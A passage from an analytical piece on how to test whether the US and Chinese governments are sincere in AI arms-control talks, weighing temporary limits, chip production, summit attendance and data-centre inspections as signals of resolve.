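If it refuses, the estimate should fall only to 36%, because an honest government may also refuse, for fear of espionage. Attending another summit would leave the estimate at 50%, since both kinds of government would go.

Tests of resolve have to suit each country. A temporary limit would reveal little about American resolve unless it restrained the leading American laboratories, or about Chinese resolve unless it covered Chinese-made chips and state projects. A rise in chip production during the talks would be a poor test of either country's resolve, because an honest government might also build a reserve in case the talks failed.

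"Gaining time" can also be innocent. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, wanted the September talks to create more time for research on controlling AI. A government with that aim would want both countries to slow down, so it should welcome a temporary mutual limit, whereas a government that wanted time to catch up or pull ahead would prefer to keep talking without a limit.

A government planning a secret breakout could pass several of these tests. It could accept a temporary limit and break it at a hidden site, or open one data centre to inspectors while preparing another. The tests are better at identifying a government that wants to avoid any limit than one that wants to limit its rival while secretly cheating.

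Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint text defining an AI incident would make the new channel more useful, but a government could sign it whatever its resolve. Observers would learn more about resolve from an agreement to try out inspections at one large data centre in each country.
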